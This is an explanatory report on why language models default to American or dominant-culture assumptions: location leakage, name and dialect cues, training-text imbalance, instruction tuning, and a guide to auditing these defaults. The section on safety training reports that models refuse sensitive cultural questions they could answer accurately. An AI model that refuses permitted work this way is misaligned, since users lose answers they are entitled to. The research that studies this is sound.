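A character's background can be realistic in each story and still misrepresent the group across many stories. If 70% of a group grew up poor, a model that always chose the most likely background would make every hero from that group poor. It is also important not to reverse the statistic. Most people in townships are Black, but that doesn't show what share of Black South Africans live in townships.

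Writing the same story for everyone also has a drawback. Wang and colleagues point out that a companion that behaves identically whatever its race may erase cultural differences and default to the dominant culture.

It is less clear that Black women get a narrower range of stories, although both Brazilian papers conclude this. In the larger study, white women's stories were concentrated in one cluster, while Black women's were spread over two. The white heroine who gives up her office job to paint is as formulaic as the Black heroine who inspires her village. The papers show convincingly that the themes differ, but they don't measure how much the stories vary within each group.

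Lutz and colleagues measured range as the average distance in meaning between self-descriptions of the same group. Descriptions of Hispanic and Middle Eastern people tended to be less varied than those of other racial groups, which supports the concern about range for those two groups.

Summaries of real lives can also be tested for bias, because they can be checked against the original. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) had open models summarise life-story interviews. The summaries emphasised work for Black women and leisure for white women, and larger models sometimes introduced more bias than smaller ones. That emphasis would be accurate if the Black women had talked more about their jobs, so each summary has to be compared with its own interview.

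## What do models infer from a user's location, name or way of writing?

Models often use facts about the user that are irrelevant to the request. When five models were told the user's country, they mentioned it in 4 to 32% of their answers to requests unrelated to place. A user's first name can shift suggestions about food, clothes and customs towards the culture the model associates with that name, although most answers stay general. Earlier messages in a conversation also change later advice, but the average differences between demographic groups are small. Models are poor at guessing a user's race from a conversation.

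### Information the user did not type

A chat product can add information to a prompt before the model receives it. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may estimate the user's country, state or city from their IP address. A VPN can make this estimate wrong because it routes the connection through another place. ChatGPT uses the device's more precise location only if the user allows it. It can also use saved memories, so a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for vegan restaurants in San Francisco.

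Names can reach the model in the same way. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI analysis in which the user's name was the most common memory.

### A search tool that assumes the United States

Software companies can also build their own products on OpenAI's models and decide what the model receives. In spring 2026, a developer reported a problem with this in *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a post on OpenAI's forum. When the developer asked GPT-5.5 "What country am I in?", it answered that it didn't know. With the web search tool available, it answered that the user was probably in the United States, even without running a search, and quoted a hidden instruction: "The user is in an estimated location of United States."

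This is one user's report, but OpenAI's developer reference confirms that the search tool sets the user's location to the United States if the developer leaves it out. Developers can avoid this by sending the location type "approximate" without naming a place. The wording of the hidden instruction is less certain because it comes from the model's own output. Another forum user tried a prompt in Japanese, and the model replied that it had received no location.

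Someone on the forum replied that the behaviour was expected and advised developers to supply a location. The developer objected that this doesn't help when they don't know where their users are. The default is also easy to miss, since OpenAI's *Web search* guide doesn't mention it in the instructions for setting a location. In OpenAI's newer Agents interface, however, the search tool receives no location if the developer leaves it out, according to OpenAI's *Web search* page for that interface.

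Auditors who turn on the older tool without setting a location may therefore be giving the model a hint that the user is American. This could have affected the *WildSEEK* results for GPT-5.4 with web search if the researchers didn't set a location.

### How often a country leaks into unrelated answers

In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan measured location leakage with 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor involving time". They paired each request with each of 193 countries, which made 19,300 planned answers per model and condition. They gave the country in a short user profile before the request, in the system prompt (a hidden instruction from the product's developer), or in both.

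| Model | System prompt | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 17.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.7% | 14.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.2% | 9.3% | 10.3% |

Newer models have since replaced the three commercial ones. The last figure for GPT-5-nano comes from only 5,363 answers.

Qwen, for example, wrote that "Time is a tide in Kiribati" for a user in that country. Claude leaked the country four times as often when it appeared in the profile as when it appeared in the system prompt. Stating the country twice increased leakage in three models but not in Claude or GPT-5-nano. A second test with 52 creative-writing prompts also found leakage in all five models, and Qwen's rate rose from 0.5% to 21.3% when both methods were used.

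The system prompt printed in the main text also included the instruction "avoid being generic", which could encourage local details and makes the system-prompt figures harder to interpret. The appendix gives other versions without that instruction.

Col and Chan counted a leak when an answer contained the country's name or any word from it longer than three letters. This test misses cities and subtler changes, such as local food, slang or family customs. Stories printed in the paper mention Bishkek and Sydney, but neither name would count unless "Kyrgyzstan" or "Australia" also appeared. They also cut answers to 500 characters, so they could have missed later mentions.

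They describe their counts as a conservative lower bound, but the rule can also produce false positives. For a user in South Africa, the word "South" alone would count as a leak. Leakage was highest for Oceania in all five models, and the word "Islands" in two of its countries' names may have slightly raised its count.

### The factor of 793

The paper's headline result is that location data increased leakage by up to 793 times, which compares Llama's 31.72% with a baseline of 0.04% when the prompt contained no location. That baseline is only eight answers out of 19,300. The unrounded counts, 6,121 and 8, give a factor of about 765. If a repeat of the baseline test produced 4 or 14 leaks, the factor would be about 1,530 or 440. The rise of nearly 32 percentage points is more stable.

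The baseline is tiny partly because the paper counts an answer only if it names the one country assigned to it. If a model mentioned the United States in a tenth of all its answers, those mentions would add just 0.05 percentage points to the baseline, because the United States is the assigned country for only one answer in 193. A baseline near zero therefore doesn't show that a model has no default country.

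One of the counts must also be wrong or come from a smaller sample. The paper lists 1,714 leaks for Llama with the profile and gives the rate as 22.29% of 19,300 answers, but 22.29% would be about 4,302 leaks. The 1,714 leaks would be 8.9% of 19,300 answers, or 22.29% of about 7,690. If 8.9% is correct, Llama leaked more with the system prompt than with the profile, which the paper reports only for GPT-5-nano.

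### A profile that says only "Unknown"

Llama also received profiles and system prompts with "Unknown" in place of the country. The paper reports leakage of 0.48% with the profile, 2.23% with the system prompt and 2.86% with both, or 12 to 72 times the baseline. It concludes that the format of a user profile can cause leakage even when the profile contains no real location.

These leaks are answers that contain the word "Unknown" rather than the name of a real place. Some use it as a place name, as in "the kingdom of Unknown", but "unknown" is also an ordinary word in stories and metaphors. The baseline counts country names, so a fair comparison would instead count how often "unknown" appears when the prompt has no profile. The result shows that Llama sometimes copies a meaningless placeholder into its answer, but not that an empty profile makes it choose a country.

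Some users may welcome leakage, such as a local detail in a story. Col and Chan acknowledge that localised answers are often useful. They tried to train two models to ignore the location, but failed.

### What a first name suggests

Pawar and colleagues tested whether a user's name leads a model to assume a culture. They took 900 common first names of Facebook users, 30 from each of 30 countries, and put each in the system prompt after "My name is". They asked general questions in English about food and drink, clothing, and traditions. They tested older versions of Aya, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral-Nemo and GPT-4o-mini.

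Another model judged whether each answer favoured one culture. An answer with suggestions from several cultures counted as unbiased. Some answers favoured a culture even without a name, most often that of the United States, Türkiye, China or Italy, so the researchers subtracted this default:

Effect of the name = share of answers favouring the culture with the name − share without a name

If 25% of answers favour Japan when the user has a Japanese name, compared with 3% when no name is given, the name raises the share by 22 percentage points.

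The largest effects, about 20 to 35 points, were for countries such as Japan, Korea and India. Names from Ireland, Brazil and the Philippines led to more general answers. For some models, names from Canada, Sweden and Switzerland made suggestions from those countries less common than with no name. The judge's labels matched human labels for 91% of test answers, so small differences between countries may come from its errors.

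Names used in several countries show the limits of this kind of guess:

| First name | Share of answers favouring each country |
|---|---|
| James | US 12.2%, UK 5.5%, Ireland 3.4%, Canada 0.6% |
| Maria | Mexico 11.5%, US 9.1%, Italy 9.0%, Spain 4.7%, Brazil 3.0%, Peru 2.0%, Portugal 0.8% |
| Ali | Türkiye 7.3%, Iran 4.7%, Morocco 3.5%, Egypt 2.2% |
| Jun | Japan 19.5%, China 10.1%, Philippines 2.8% |

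A Portuguese user called Maria is therefore much more likely to get Mexican suggestions than Portuguese ones. But most answers don't assume a culture. Overall, 4% of answers were biased when the user's name was shared between countries, and 7% when it wasn't.

The researchers also asked models to list the countries a name might come from and then to choose one. For 92.5% of the Canadian names, the models listed Canada but chose another country. Pawar and colleagues call this the flattening of cultural identities. It happens partly because the models had to choose a single country. The United States has many more people than Canada, so it is the better guess for a name that is equally common in both. The guess becomes a problem when a product acts on it without telling the user.

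### Do answers change with the way a user writes?

A user's writing may also contain clues about age, gender or ethnicity. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether such clues change models' answers. They took 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots and added the same questions about medicine, law, government benefits, politics and salaries to the end of each one. The answer was always "yes", "no" or a number, and it should not have depended on who was asking.

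Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, both now old, answered users differently depending on their group. In some subjects, answers to more than half of the questions differed by a statistically significant amount between Black and white users or between women and men. Both models were more likely with women than with men to give answers that fit a liberal view of politically charged facts, such as the effects of climate change. They also recommended lower salaries to most non-white groups than to white users, but the gaps were small, the largest being just over $400.

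The figure of more than half makes the effect sound larger than it is. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers compared the probability of "yes", which can change without changing the answer. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so small influences could have more effect. The test doesn't isolate writing style either, because the conversations differ in subject and some users may have stated their identity. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the results may not apply well to Black Americans.

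Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, measured these differences in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. They used the same conversations and a second collection from India and the United States, and recorded the models' actual answers instead of probabilities. The largest significant gap between groups was 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 questions out of 50. For salaries, the largest significant gap was $571, but individual conversations could change the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

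The topic of the earlier conversation was generally the best predictor of the advice. Users who had discussed luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and those who had discussed budgets or looking for a job got lower ones. The next table shows the average difference between Gemma's salary recommendations to two users:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
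| Different demographic groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

The gap between two users' recommendations grew by about $180 if they had discussed different topics and by at most $14 if they belonged to different groups. Two users from the same group who had discussed the same topic still got recommendations almost $1,500 apart, so the broad topic labels leave most of the variation unexplained.

Topics can still disadvantage a group, because people don't choose them at random. For example, younger users talked more about looking for a job, which helps explain their slightly lower salary recommendations. Neplenbroek and colleagues call topics a proxy for demographic groups, but the evidence for this is limited, since taking topic into account reduced the influence of demographic traits by only about 14%.

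They also asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess users' traits from the conversations. It did better than the baseline, always guessing the largest group, on only two of seven traits, gender and English proficiency. For ethnicity, it scored 68, compared with 73 for the baseline.

### Names, dialect and stated race compared

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways to signal that a US user is Black or white. They stated the user's race, gave a first name, added an earlier conversation, or rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. In one prompt, "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss".

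They then asked three models whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue indicated a Black user. The ranges for names cover three lists.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% |

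The third model, OLMo 2 7B, correctly identified the race of 65% of the users whose race was stated but guessed "white" for nearly everyone else. With no cue, Llama and OLMo also guessed "white" almost every time, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". In the two smaller models, white is therefore the default identity for users as well.

A model can treat a dialect differently without linking it to a race. OLMo never guessed that a user who wrote in the dialect was Black, yet the dialect affected its answers more than it affected the other two models' answers. In the test, which covered advice on health, salaries and the law, OLMo's results for users who wrote in the dialect ranged from 8% lower to 8% higher than for users who wrote in standard English, depending on the kind of advice.

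The choice of cue can also reverse an audit's conclusion. In eight of the nine comparisons between Black and white users (the three kinds of advice in each of three models), at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured white users. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues) likewise found that the choice among six cues could change conclusions about bias in seven models, although the cues' overall effects were highly correlated. A test that uses only names can't show how a model treats users who write in a dialect.

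## Why do models have these defaults?

The defaults probably begin with the training text, which is mostly in English and mostly uses American forms. Further training to follow requests makes models mention the American answer more often, partly because they then list more answers. Models have often learned the local fact but don't use it unless the prompt names the country. Safety training makes some models withhold answers about sensitive values, but it doesn't explain why they give the wrong emergency number.

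Some of the evidence is causal because researchers changed one thing, such as the training data or a model's internal activity, and kept everything else the same. Comparisons between existing languages or models show only correlation, because the languages or models differ in many ways at once.

### English and American training text

A base model learns to give high probability to whatever usually comes next in its training text. Suppose 911 follows "the emergency number is" on 60% of English web pages, while 112 and 999 follow on 20% each. A model that reproduces these frequencies will answer 911 60% of the time. If it is set to always choose the most probable answer, it will answer 911 every time, so a modest majority in the text can become a fixed default.

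FineWeb, a public collection of web pages for training models, contains over 15 trillion tokens of English. Its companion for other languages contains over 3 trillion words in 1,868 combinations of language and script, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). At a typical rate of three-quarters of a word per token, that is nearly four times as much English as all the other languages combined. Wang and Suresh note that only about 8% of Llama 3's training tokens were non-English text.

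Many smaller languages also have little text about local life. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that in about 70% of its language-script combinations, more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. Bible translations don't include local facts such as a country's current tax rules or emergency numbers. The shortage matters less for languages such as Spanish and Korean, which have plenty of other text.

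The English text itself leans American. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "color" and "colour", in six collections of training text. For each pair they calculated

American share = American count / (American count + British count)

American spellings made up 73 to 87% of the total, depending on the collection, and American vocabulary made up 61 to 75%.

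American forms are clearly over-represented in these shares relative to population, because India, Nigeria, Australia and many other countries largely follow British conventions. The imbalance is smaller when the United States is compared with Britain alone. The United States has about five times as many people, so American forms would make up about 83% if everyone in the two countries wrote the same amount. These shares don't measure how much of the text is about American law or holidays.

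Models' answers also lean American. When Nayeem and Rafiei put ordinary English questions to ten models, all now old, between 66% and 79% of each model's answers were closer to American than to British usage. StableLM 2, from a British company, scored 74% on the more formal questions, and the program that splits its text into tokens handled the test words exactly as GPT-4's does. Asking GPT-4o for British English reduced its American share on the more formal questions from 79% to 45%. These results fit the training-text explanation, but they are only correlations, and companies rarely publish the exact text they train on.

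### Countries linked to each language

Prompts in Chinese drew answers about China, which the amount of English in the training text can't explain. Wang and Suresh suggest that legal terms in each language usually appear near the institutions of one country. In English, "income tax" often appears near American agencies and statutes, while Chinese legal terms may appear near mainland institutions more often than near those of other Chinese-speaking places. This would also explain why American and Chinese models showed the same pattern. But Wang and Suresh's audit could not separate the effects of training text from those of tuning, translation or hidden instructions.

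Language affects which countries appear in a dataset. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) compared English captions in a collection of images with an equal mix of French, German, Spanish and Japanese captions. The distribution of countries changed, but economically prominent countries still made up a substantial share, so text in several languages may still favour rich countries.

### An experiment with news articles

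Researchers can test the role of training text directly by training models from scratch. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 35 small models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) on English-language news from four continents, using the same number of tokens for each. For some models, each article began with its web address, country and continent. For others, the data included only the title and the article, similar to most training text, which comes without its source.

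One test used 1,700 questions whose answers differ between two countries, such as which agency publishes the census. The prompt gave the country separately from the question. A model passed if it favoured the right answer for each of the two countries:

| Model size | Trained without sources | Trained with sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

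The models of each size differed only in whether they saw the sources, so this is causal evidence that removing sources makes it harder for models to match facts to places. But the effect is small. Tripling the model's size helped far more, and even the best model failed on about three-quarters of the pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the gain could be due to chance differences between training runs.

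They also trained models with one continent left out of the data. These models were worse at predicting news from that continent, and labelling the articles with their source did not make up for the missing text. This shows that a model needs text from a region to write about it well.

Neither experiment tests the main claim about American dominance. To test it, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different proportions of American text and compare their defaults.

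### Web text and harmful stereotypes

If a shortage of text caused stereotypes, models should produce more of them in languages with less text on the web. Le Jeune and colleagues tested this for the ten languages in *StereoTales*, using each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web.

Italian and Dutch had the most distinct harmful associations (171 and 170), ahead of Arabic (157) and English (150). The rank correlation between a language's share of the web and its number of associations was 0.18, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.63). When the researchers instead counted an association once for every model that produced it, the correlation rose to 0.56 (p = 0.10). If there was any relationship by this second measure, languages with more text had more harmful output.

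With only ten languages, a correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The British raters may also have overlooked stereotypes specific to Hindi, Arabic or Ukrainian, which would make output in languages with little web text seem less stereotyped than it is.

The result is evidence against a simple link between the amount of text in a language and the number of stereotypes. Training text could still matter, because even a small amount of text can be full of stereotypes. The result also isn't evidence of which country a model assumes.

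All 23 models showed much the same distribution of harmful associations across the ten languages, whichever company made them. Similar training text or similar tuning data could explain this.

### How instruction tuning adds American answers

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared about a dozen open-weight base models with their instruction-tuned versions. A base model may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, so they began every prompt with three solved examples on neutral subjects such as arithmetic.

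Tuning raised US bias in every model family and tended to lower regional bias, the uneven treatment of countries that share a language. Each tuned model started as the base model it was compared with, so the further training must have caused these changes. But tuning combines example answers, human preferences and safety data, and this comparison can't show which was responsible. Larger models had higher US bias both before and after tuning.

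The proposed explanation is that tuned models list more answers to be helpful. A base model asked in Korean for the international phone code might give only Korea's, while a tuned model might add those of the United States and Japan. Across the model pairs, the increase in valid answers per question had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in US bias. Its correlation with the fall in regional bias was 0.47 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.146).

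The 0.95 figure is less impressive than it seems because the two measures overlap. A response counts toward US bias if it includes the American answer, so longer lists are more likely to count. For languages with a single locale, such as Hebrew, the scoring seems to cover only the local and American answers, so a second answer would have to be American. Longer lists also tend to reduce regional bias automatically, since they include more of the countries that share the language.

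Mor-Lan and colleagues state that models consistently choose the United States as the extra example, but the correlation alone doesn't show this. A fairer test would check whether tuned models add the American answer more often than, say, the British or Indian one.

Tuning data could also favour American usage because it contains more American forms than British ones. Nayeem and Rafiei found this in all 21 public tuning datasets they examined. The American share was 76% overall and 87% in data used to teach models which answers are safer.

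They also compared sentences that differed only in one American or British form, and measured how unexpected each sentence was to a model:

Average surprise = −(sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities) / number of tokens

The British version was less predictable for all ten models tested, even when both versions had the same number of tokens. The ten models were base and tuned versions from five families, and the gap was larger after tuning in every family. This again shows that tuning as a whole had an effect, but not that the American spellings in the tuning data caused it. Nayeem and Rafiei say that testing this would require a controlled experiment.

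### Knowledge that models have but don't use

Veselovsky and colleagues found that the gap between English questions that stated the country and questions in a local language was smaller in larger models. It fell from 35 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B to 22 in Gemma 2 27B, and from 37 in the small Llama 3.1 model to 20 in the large one. Part of the gap in GPT-4o came from caution, as it declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when no country was stated.

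The researchers examined Gemma 2 9B, which processes text in 42 successive layers, to find where the country affects the answer. They used activation patching, which copies the model's internal activity from one prompt into its processing of another.

For example, an English prompt asks which name is common "here", with (1) George and (2) Sergey as the options, and the model chooses 1. A Russian translation labels the same options A and B. The researchers copied the activity at the last token of the Russian prompt into the English run, one layer at a time:

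- In early layers, the copy made little difference, and the model still chose George.
- In late layers, the model gave a letter, so the copy had carried over the finished answer to the Russian prompt.
- Between about layers 23 and 30, the model became more likely to answer "2", for Sergey. The Russian prompt had no option 2, so the copy must have carried a preference for the local name instead of a finished answer.

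Copying activity from a prompt that stated the country had a stronger effect, and the same layers mattered. This is causal evidence, because the text of the English prompt never changed. It also helps explain why prompt language is an unreliable cue, because language seems to produce a weaker version of the signal that comes from naming the country.

The researchers then looked for a direction in the model's activity that separates local answers from default ones. If *h* is the list of numbers that describes the activity in one layer, the direction *v* is

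*v* = average *h* with a country stated − average *h* with no country stated

Adding a multiple of *v* to the model's activity made local answers more common, and subtracting it made American ones more common. The table shows the share of local answers when *v* came from prompts in the local languages. Each question had two options, so random guessing would give 50% local answers.

| Questions | No country stated | No country stated, direction added | Country stated |
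|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| First names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Cultural questions generated by a model | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| Cultural questions from an earlier benchmark | 75% | 77% | 86% |

The direction closed about two-thirds of the gap for cities but only about a sixth for the earlier benchmark's questions. It may work best when the model only has to recognise what sounds local.

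A direction averaged over other languages also raised the share of local answers in a language left out of the average, for example from 55% to 69% in Russian. The other option in these questions was always American, so the direction might have represented only "not American". The improvement was similar when the options came from several cultures, which makes this less likely.

These experiments show that Gemma 2 9B can fail to use local knowledge it has. They don't show why it learned to favour American answers, so they complement the training-text explanation. The model is also old and fairly small, and the study covered only five languages.

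### Answers that safety training holds back

A model may also refuse to express a local opinion that it has learned. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models with surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The models included GPT-5, which newer versions have replaced, and open-weight models from the OLMo 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen families.

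The researchers classed 29 of the 864 questions as sensitive, including those on homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. They asked each question in three ways: with no nationality mentioned, with an instruction to imagine being (for example) Egyptian, and as a question about how an average Egyptian would respond. They used each framing in English and in Arabic, Persian or Turkish.

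Instruction-tuned models refused 24% of the sensitive questions, compared with 12% of harmless ones, such as those about the importance of family. In the largest OLMo model, refusals of sensitive questions rose with each stage of tuning, from 9% to 19% and then 36%. The answers it still gave did not become less accurate, which suggests that tuning changed the model's refusal behavior more than its knowledge.

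The researchers estimated what a model would have answered if it had not refused. Even as it begins a refusal, a model gives some probability to each numbered option. Suppose the probabilities of options 1 to 4 are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, for an average answer of 3.1. The researchers scored such averages, and the answers that models actually gave, by their distance from the survey average:

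Score = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (highest option − lowest option)

On the sensitive questions, the hidden answers scored 0.718 and the answers models gave freely scored 0.690. The hidden answers were more accurate in 19 of 23 tuned models.

Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training often blocks accurate knowledge instead of erasing it. But the scores for refused and answered cases differ by only less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, and the two groups involve different mixes of questions and countries. The average difference did not hold up on a broader set of 222 questions, chosen using sensitivity ratings from three of the tested models.

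The causal evidence comes from experiments that changed a model's internal activity while it was writing. These changes could make refusals more or less common. With refusals reduced, the model gave the answer that its hidden probabilities had favoured. This supports the idea that the refusal and the underlying answer are separate, but one of the two experiments covered only eight of the sensitive questions in a single model.

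Suppression also explains only some of the failures. Models often refused 11 of the 29 sensitive questions but were fairly accurate when they answered. They readily gave inaccurate answers to nine others, mostly about gender equality, and did reasonably well on the remaining nine. GPT-5 rarely refused and had the highest accuracy on sensitive questions, so tuning a model well doesn't require suppressing these answers.

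Asking the model how an average person from the country would respond reduced refusals and brought its average answer closer to the survey. This improved accuracy 2.6 times as much as asking the model to imagine being that person. But it also concentrated the model's probabilities around one answer, so they reflected the range of opinion within a country less well.

This explanation applies only to a narrow group of topics on which models decline to answer. It does not explain why models default to American phone numbers or tax rules, since there is no reason for safety training to block those topics.

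### Why Arabic prompts blur the differences between countries

The same study also found that models prompted in Arabic gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of the questions, compared with 46.5% in English. Iraq and Sudan, for example, got nearly the same answers. Some identical answers may be correct, because countries can share an opinion and many questions have only a few options. But the surveys show real differences between these countries, and the questions were the same in both languages.

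Refusals don't seem to be the cause. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns, on one Llama model and two versions of an OLMo model. They scored how well each pattern identified a language or a country, where 1 is perfect. The best pattern for Arabic scored about 0.77, but the best patterns for individual countries scored only 0.13 to 0.21. Arabic script may therefore produce a signal so strong that it outweighs the name of the country.

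This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not report switching off the Arabic pattern to see whether the countries' answers became more distinct. ALLaM, a model specialised in Arabic, gave identical answers to only 22.6% of the questions. That suggests more training on Arabic text could help, although ALLaM also differs from the other models in other ways.

Prompts in the local language also made nearly all the models less accurate, by an average of 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1. Zahraei and colleagues could not tell whether this came from weaker cultural knowledge or from a weaker command of Arabic, Persian and Turkish.

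### How race and place are connected inside a model

Identity terms may change a story's setting because models store race together with places, languages and names. *Tracing the Latent Threads* examined this in small, older versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise racial groups from a model's internal activity. They then searched for neurons that pushed the activity in the same direction and checked which words each neuron made more likely.

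Some neurons promoted racial labels such as "Black" or "Asian", others promoted places or surnames, and no single neuron represented a group. In Llama, one neuron linked to Asian identity promoted "Beijing", while another promoted "Huang" and "Wang". Neurons in all three models connected Native Americans with colonialism.

These links partly reflect the texts the researchers used. When they trained the classifier on medical notes in which a patient's language or country was the only clue to race, the words most closely tied to white patients included "Russian" and "Moscow". Russian was the most common language among the white patients in those notes.

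The study also tested whether neurons linked to a particular group cause models to misidentify a patient's race. The models first had to guess from such notes whether a patient was white, Black or Asian. Llama labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. The researchers then reversed the effect of neurons linked to the wrong group and retested the cases each model had got wrong. Reversing the neurons linked to explicit racial labels removed the most common error in all three models. Reversing those linked to countries and languages worked less well, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information.

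At the right strength, about 80% of Llama's new guesses were right, as were all of Qwen's and 75% of Mistral's. These rates are less impressive than they sound, because a model that can no longer answer "Asian" has only "white" and "Black" left and may get the right answer by elimination. Qwen and Mistral also had only 27 and 16 of these errors to correct.

The experiment shows that these neurons affect guesses about race. It did not test fiction, so it doesn't show whether a neuron promoting both "Mississippi" and "Jamaica" leads a model to set a story about a Black woman in either place.

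## How can you measure a model's defaults yourself?

You can measure a model's default by collecting many answers to a set of prompts that don't specify a country, then using a rule to record which country each answer assumes. Repeating the test with one thing changed, such as the prompt language or an identity term, shows whether that change affects the default. The arithmetic is simple, but the result can mislead if you use too few different prompts or compare the answers with an unsuitable baseline.

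### A worked example

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the word "Black" makes a model more likely to set a story in the United States, and whether it does so equally in English and Portuguese. The auditor asks for 200 stories about a nurse and 200 about a Black nurse in each language. All the results in this example are invented. The table shows how many of the stories take place in the United States:

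| Prompt language | A nurse | A Black nurse | Effect of "Black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 120 of 200 (60%) | 168 of 200 (84%) | +24 points |
| Portuguese | 8 of 200 (4%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | +6 points |

The effect is 24 − 6 = 18 points larger in English.

Each request needs its own conversation, because a model that can see its earlier stories may vary the next one. For this reason, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) sent every request separately when they had four models invent over 1.5 million American workers for *Generating the Modal Worker*.

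Another 800 stories would give slightly different percentages. If all the stories are independent, the standard error of the 18-point difference is

√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.84 × 0.16 + 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 200] = 0.050

or 5 points. The 95% interval is 18 ± 1.96 × 5, or about 8 to 28 points.

Ratios lead to the opposite conclusion. "Black" makes an American setting 1.4 times as common in English (84% / 60%) but 2.5 times as common in Portuguese (10% / 4%). Percentage points show how many stories change. The Portuguese ratio depends heavily on eight stories. The auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results and publish all four percentages.

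### Resampling whole prompts

The interval of 8 to 28 is too narrow if the stories come from only a few prompts. Suppose the auditor used five subjects, with 40 stories per subject in each of the four groups:

| Subject of the story | English, nurse | English, Black nurse | Portuguese, nurse | Portuguese, Black nurse | Difference between the two effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day at work | 80% | 90% | 5% | 10% | 5 |
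| A patient's bill | 90% | 90% | 5% | 10% | −5 |
| A train journey home | 20% | 80% | 0% | 10% | 50 |
| A night shift | 65% | 80% | 5% | 10% | 10 |
| Winning an award | 45% | 80% | 5% | 10% | 30 |
| Average | 60% | 84% | 4% | 10% | 18 |

Two of the five subjects account for most of the 18-point average. Five other subjects might give a very different average, and writing more stories about the original five would not reveal this.

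Resampling whole prompts accounts for this. The auditor draws at random from the five subjects five times, allowing repeats, so one subject may appear twice and another not at all. All the stories on a subject, in both languages, stay together. The auditor averages the differences for the five subjects drawn and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval, which here runs from 2 to 37 points.

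Even this interval is too narrow, because five subjects are too few to show reliably how much subjects vary. A standard small-sample formula, based on the *t*-distribution, gives −9 to 45, which includes zero. Fifty prompts with four stories each would produce the same number of stories as five prompts with 40 each, and would usually give a more reliable answer.

Wang and Suresh resampled both prompts and models in their audit of legal questions, keeping the English and Chinese versions of each prompt together. When the four American models had to give one answer, they applied China's rules 58 percentage points more often in Chinese than in English. Resampling gave an interval of 20 to 85 points for this difference, while treating every answer as independent would have given about 52 to 64.

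Most of that uncertainty came from the small number of models. Leaving out one model at a time gave results from 49 to 77 points, while leaving out one subject area gave results from 55 to 59. An auditor who tests a single model avoids this problem, but the result applies only to that model.

### Wording and translating the prompts

A translated question must be as ambiguous as the original. Mor-Lan and colleagues told LocQA's translators to use general words for institutions and to avoid phrases such as "your country". They also let them translate "independence day" as "liberation day" where that sounded more natural and still fitted several countries.

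The nurse prompts are difficult to translate exactly. Portuguese has separate words for a male nurse (*enfermeiro*) and a female one (*enfermeira*), so the translation suggests a gender that English leaves open. The auditor could use each form in half of the Portuguese prompts and specify the gender in the English ones too. The prompt about a train journey also hints at a country, because a train is a *trem* in Brazil and a *comboio* in Portugal.

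Native speakers can catch such problems, so Le Jeune and colleagues relied on them. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues instead corrected machine translations, which made it practical to cover 1,320 questions in 24 languages.

The English prompts also need controls. "A Black nurse" adds both a word and a race to "a nurse", so the auditor should ask for stories about "a tall nurse" and "a white nurse" too. If "white" increases American settings as much as "Black" does, the effect comes from mentioning any race.

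### Stories that name no country

Many stories contain no clue to the country, and they need a code of their own. How the auditor counts them can change the result. Suppose the English stories in the example divide like this:

| Setting | A nurse | A Black nurse |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 120 | 168 |
| Another country | 20 | 20 |
| No country given | 60 | 12 |

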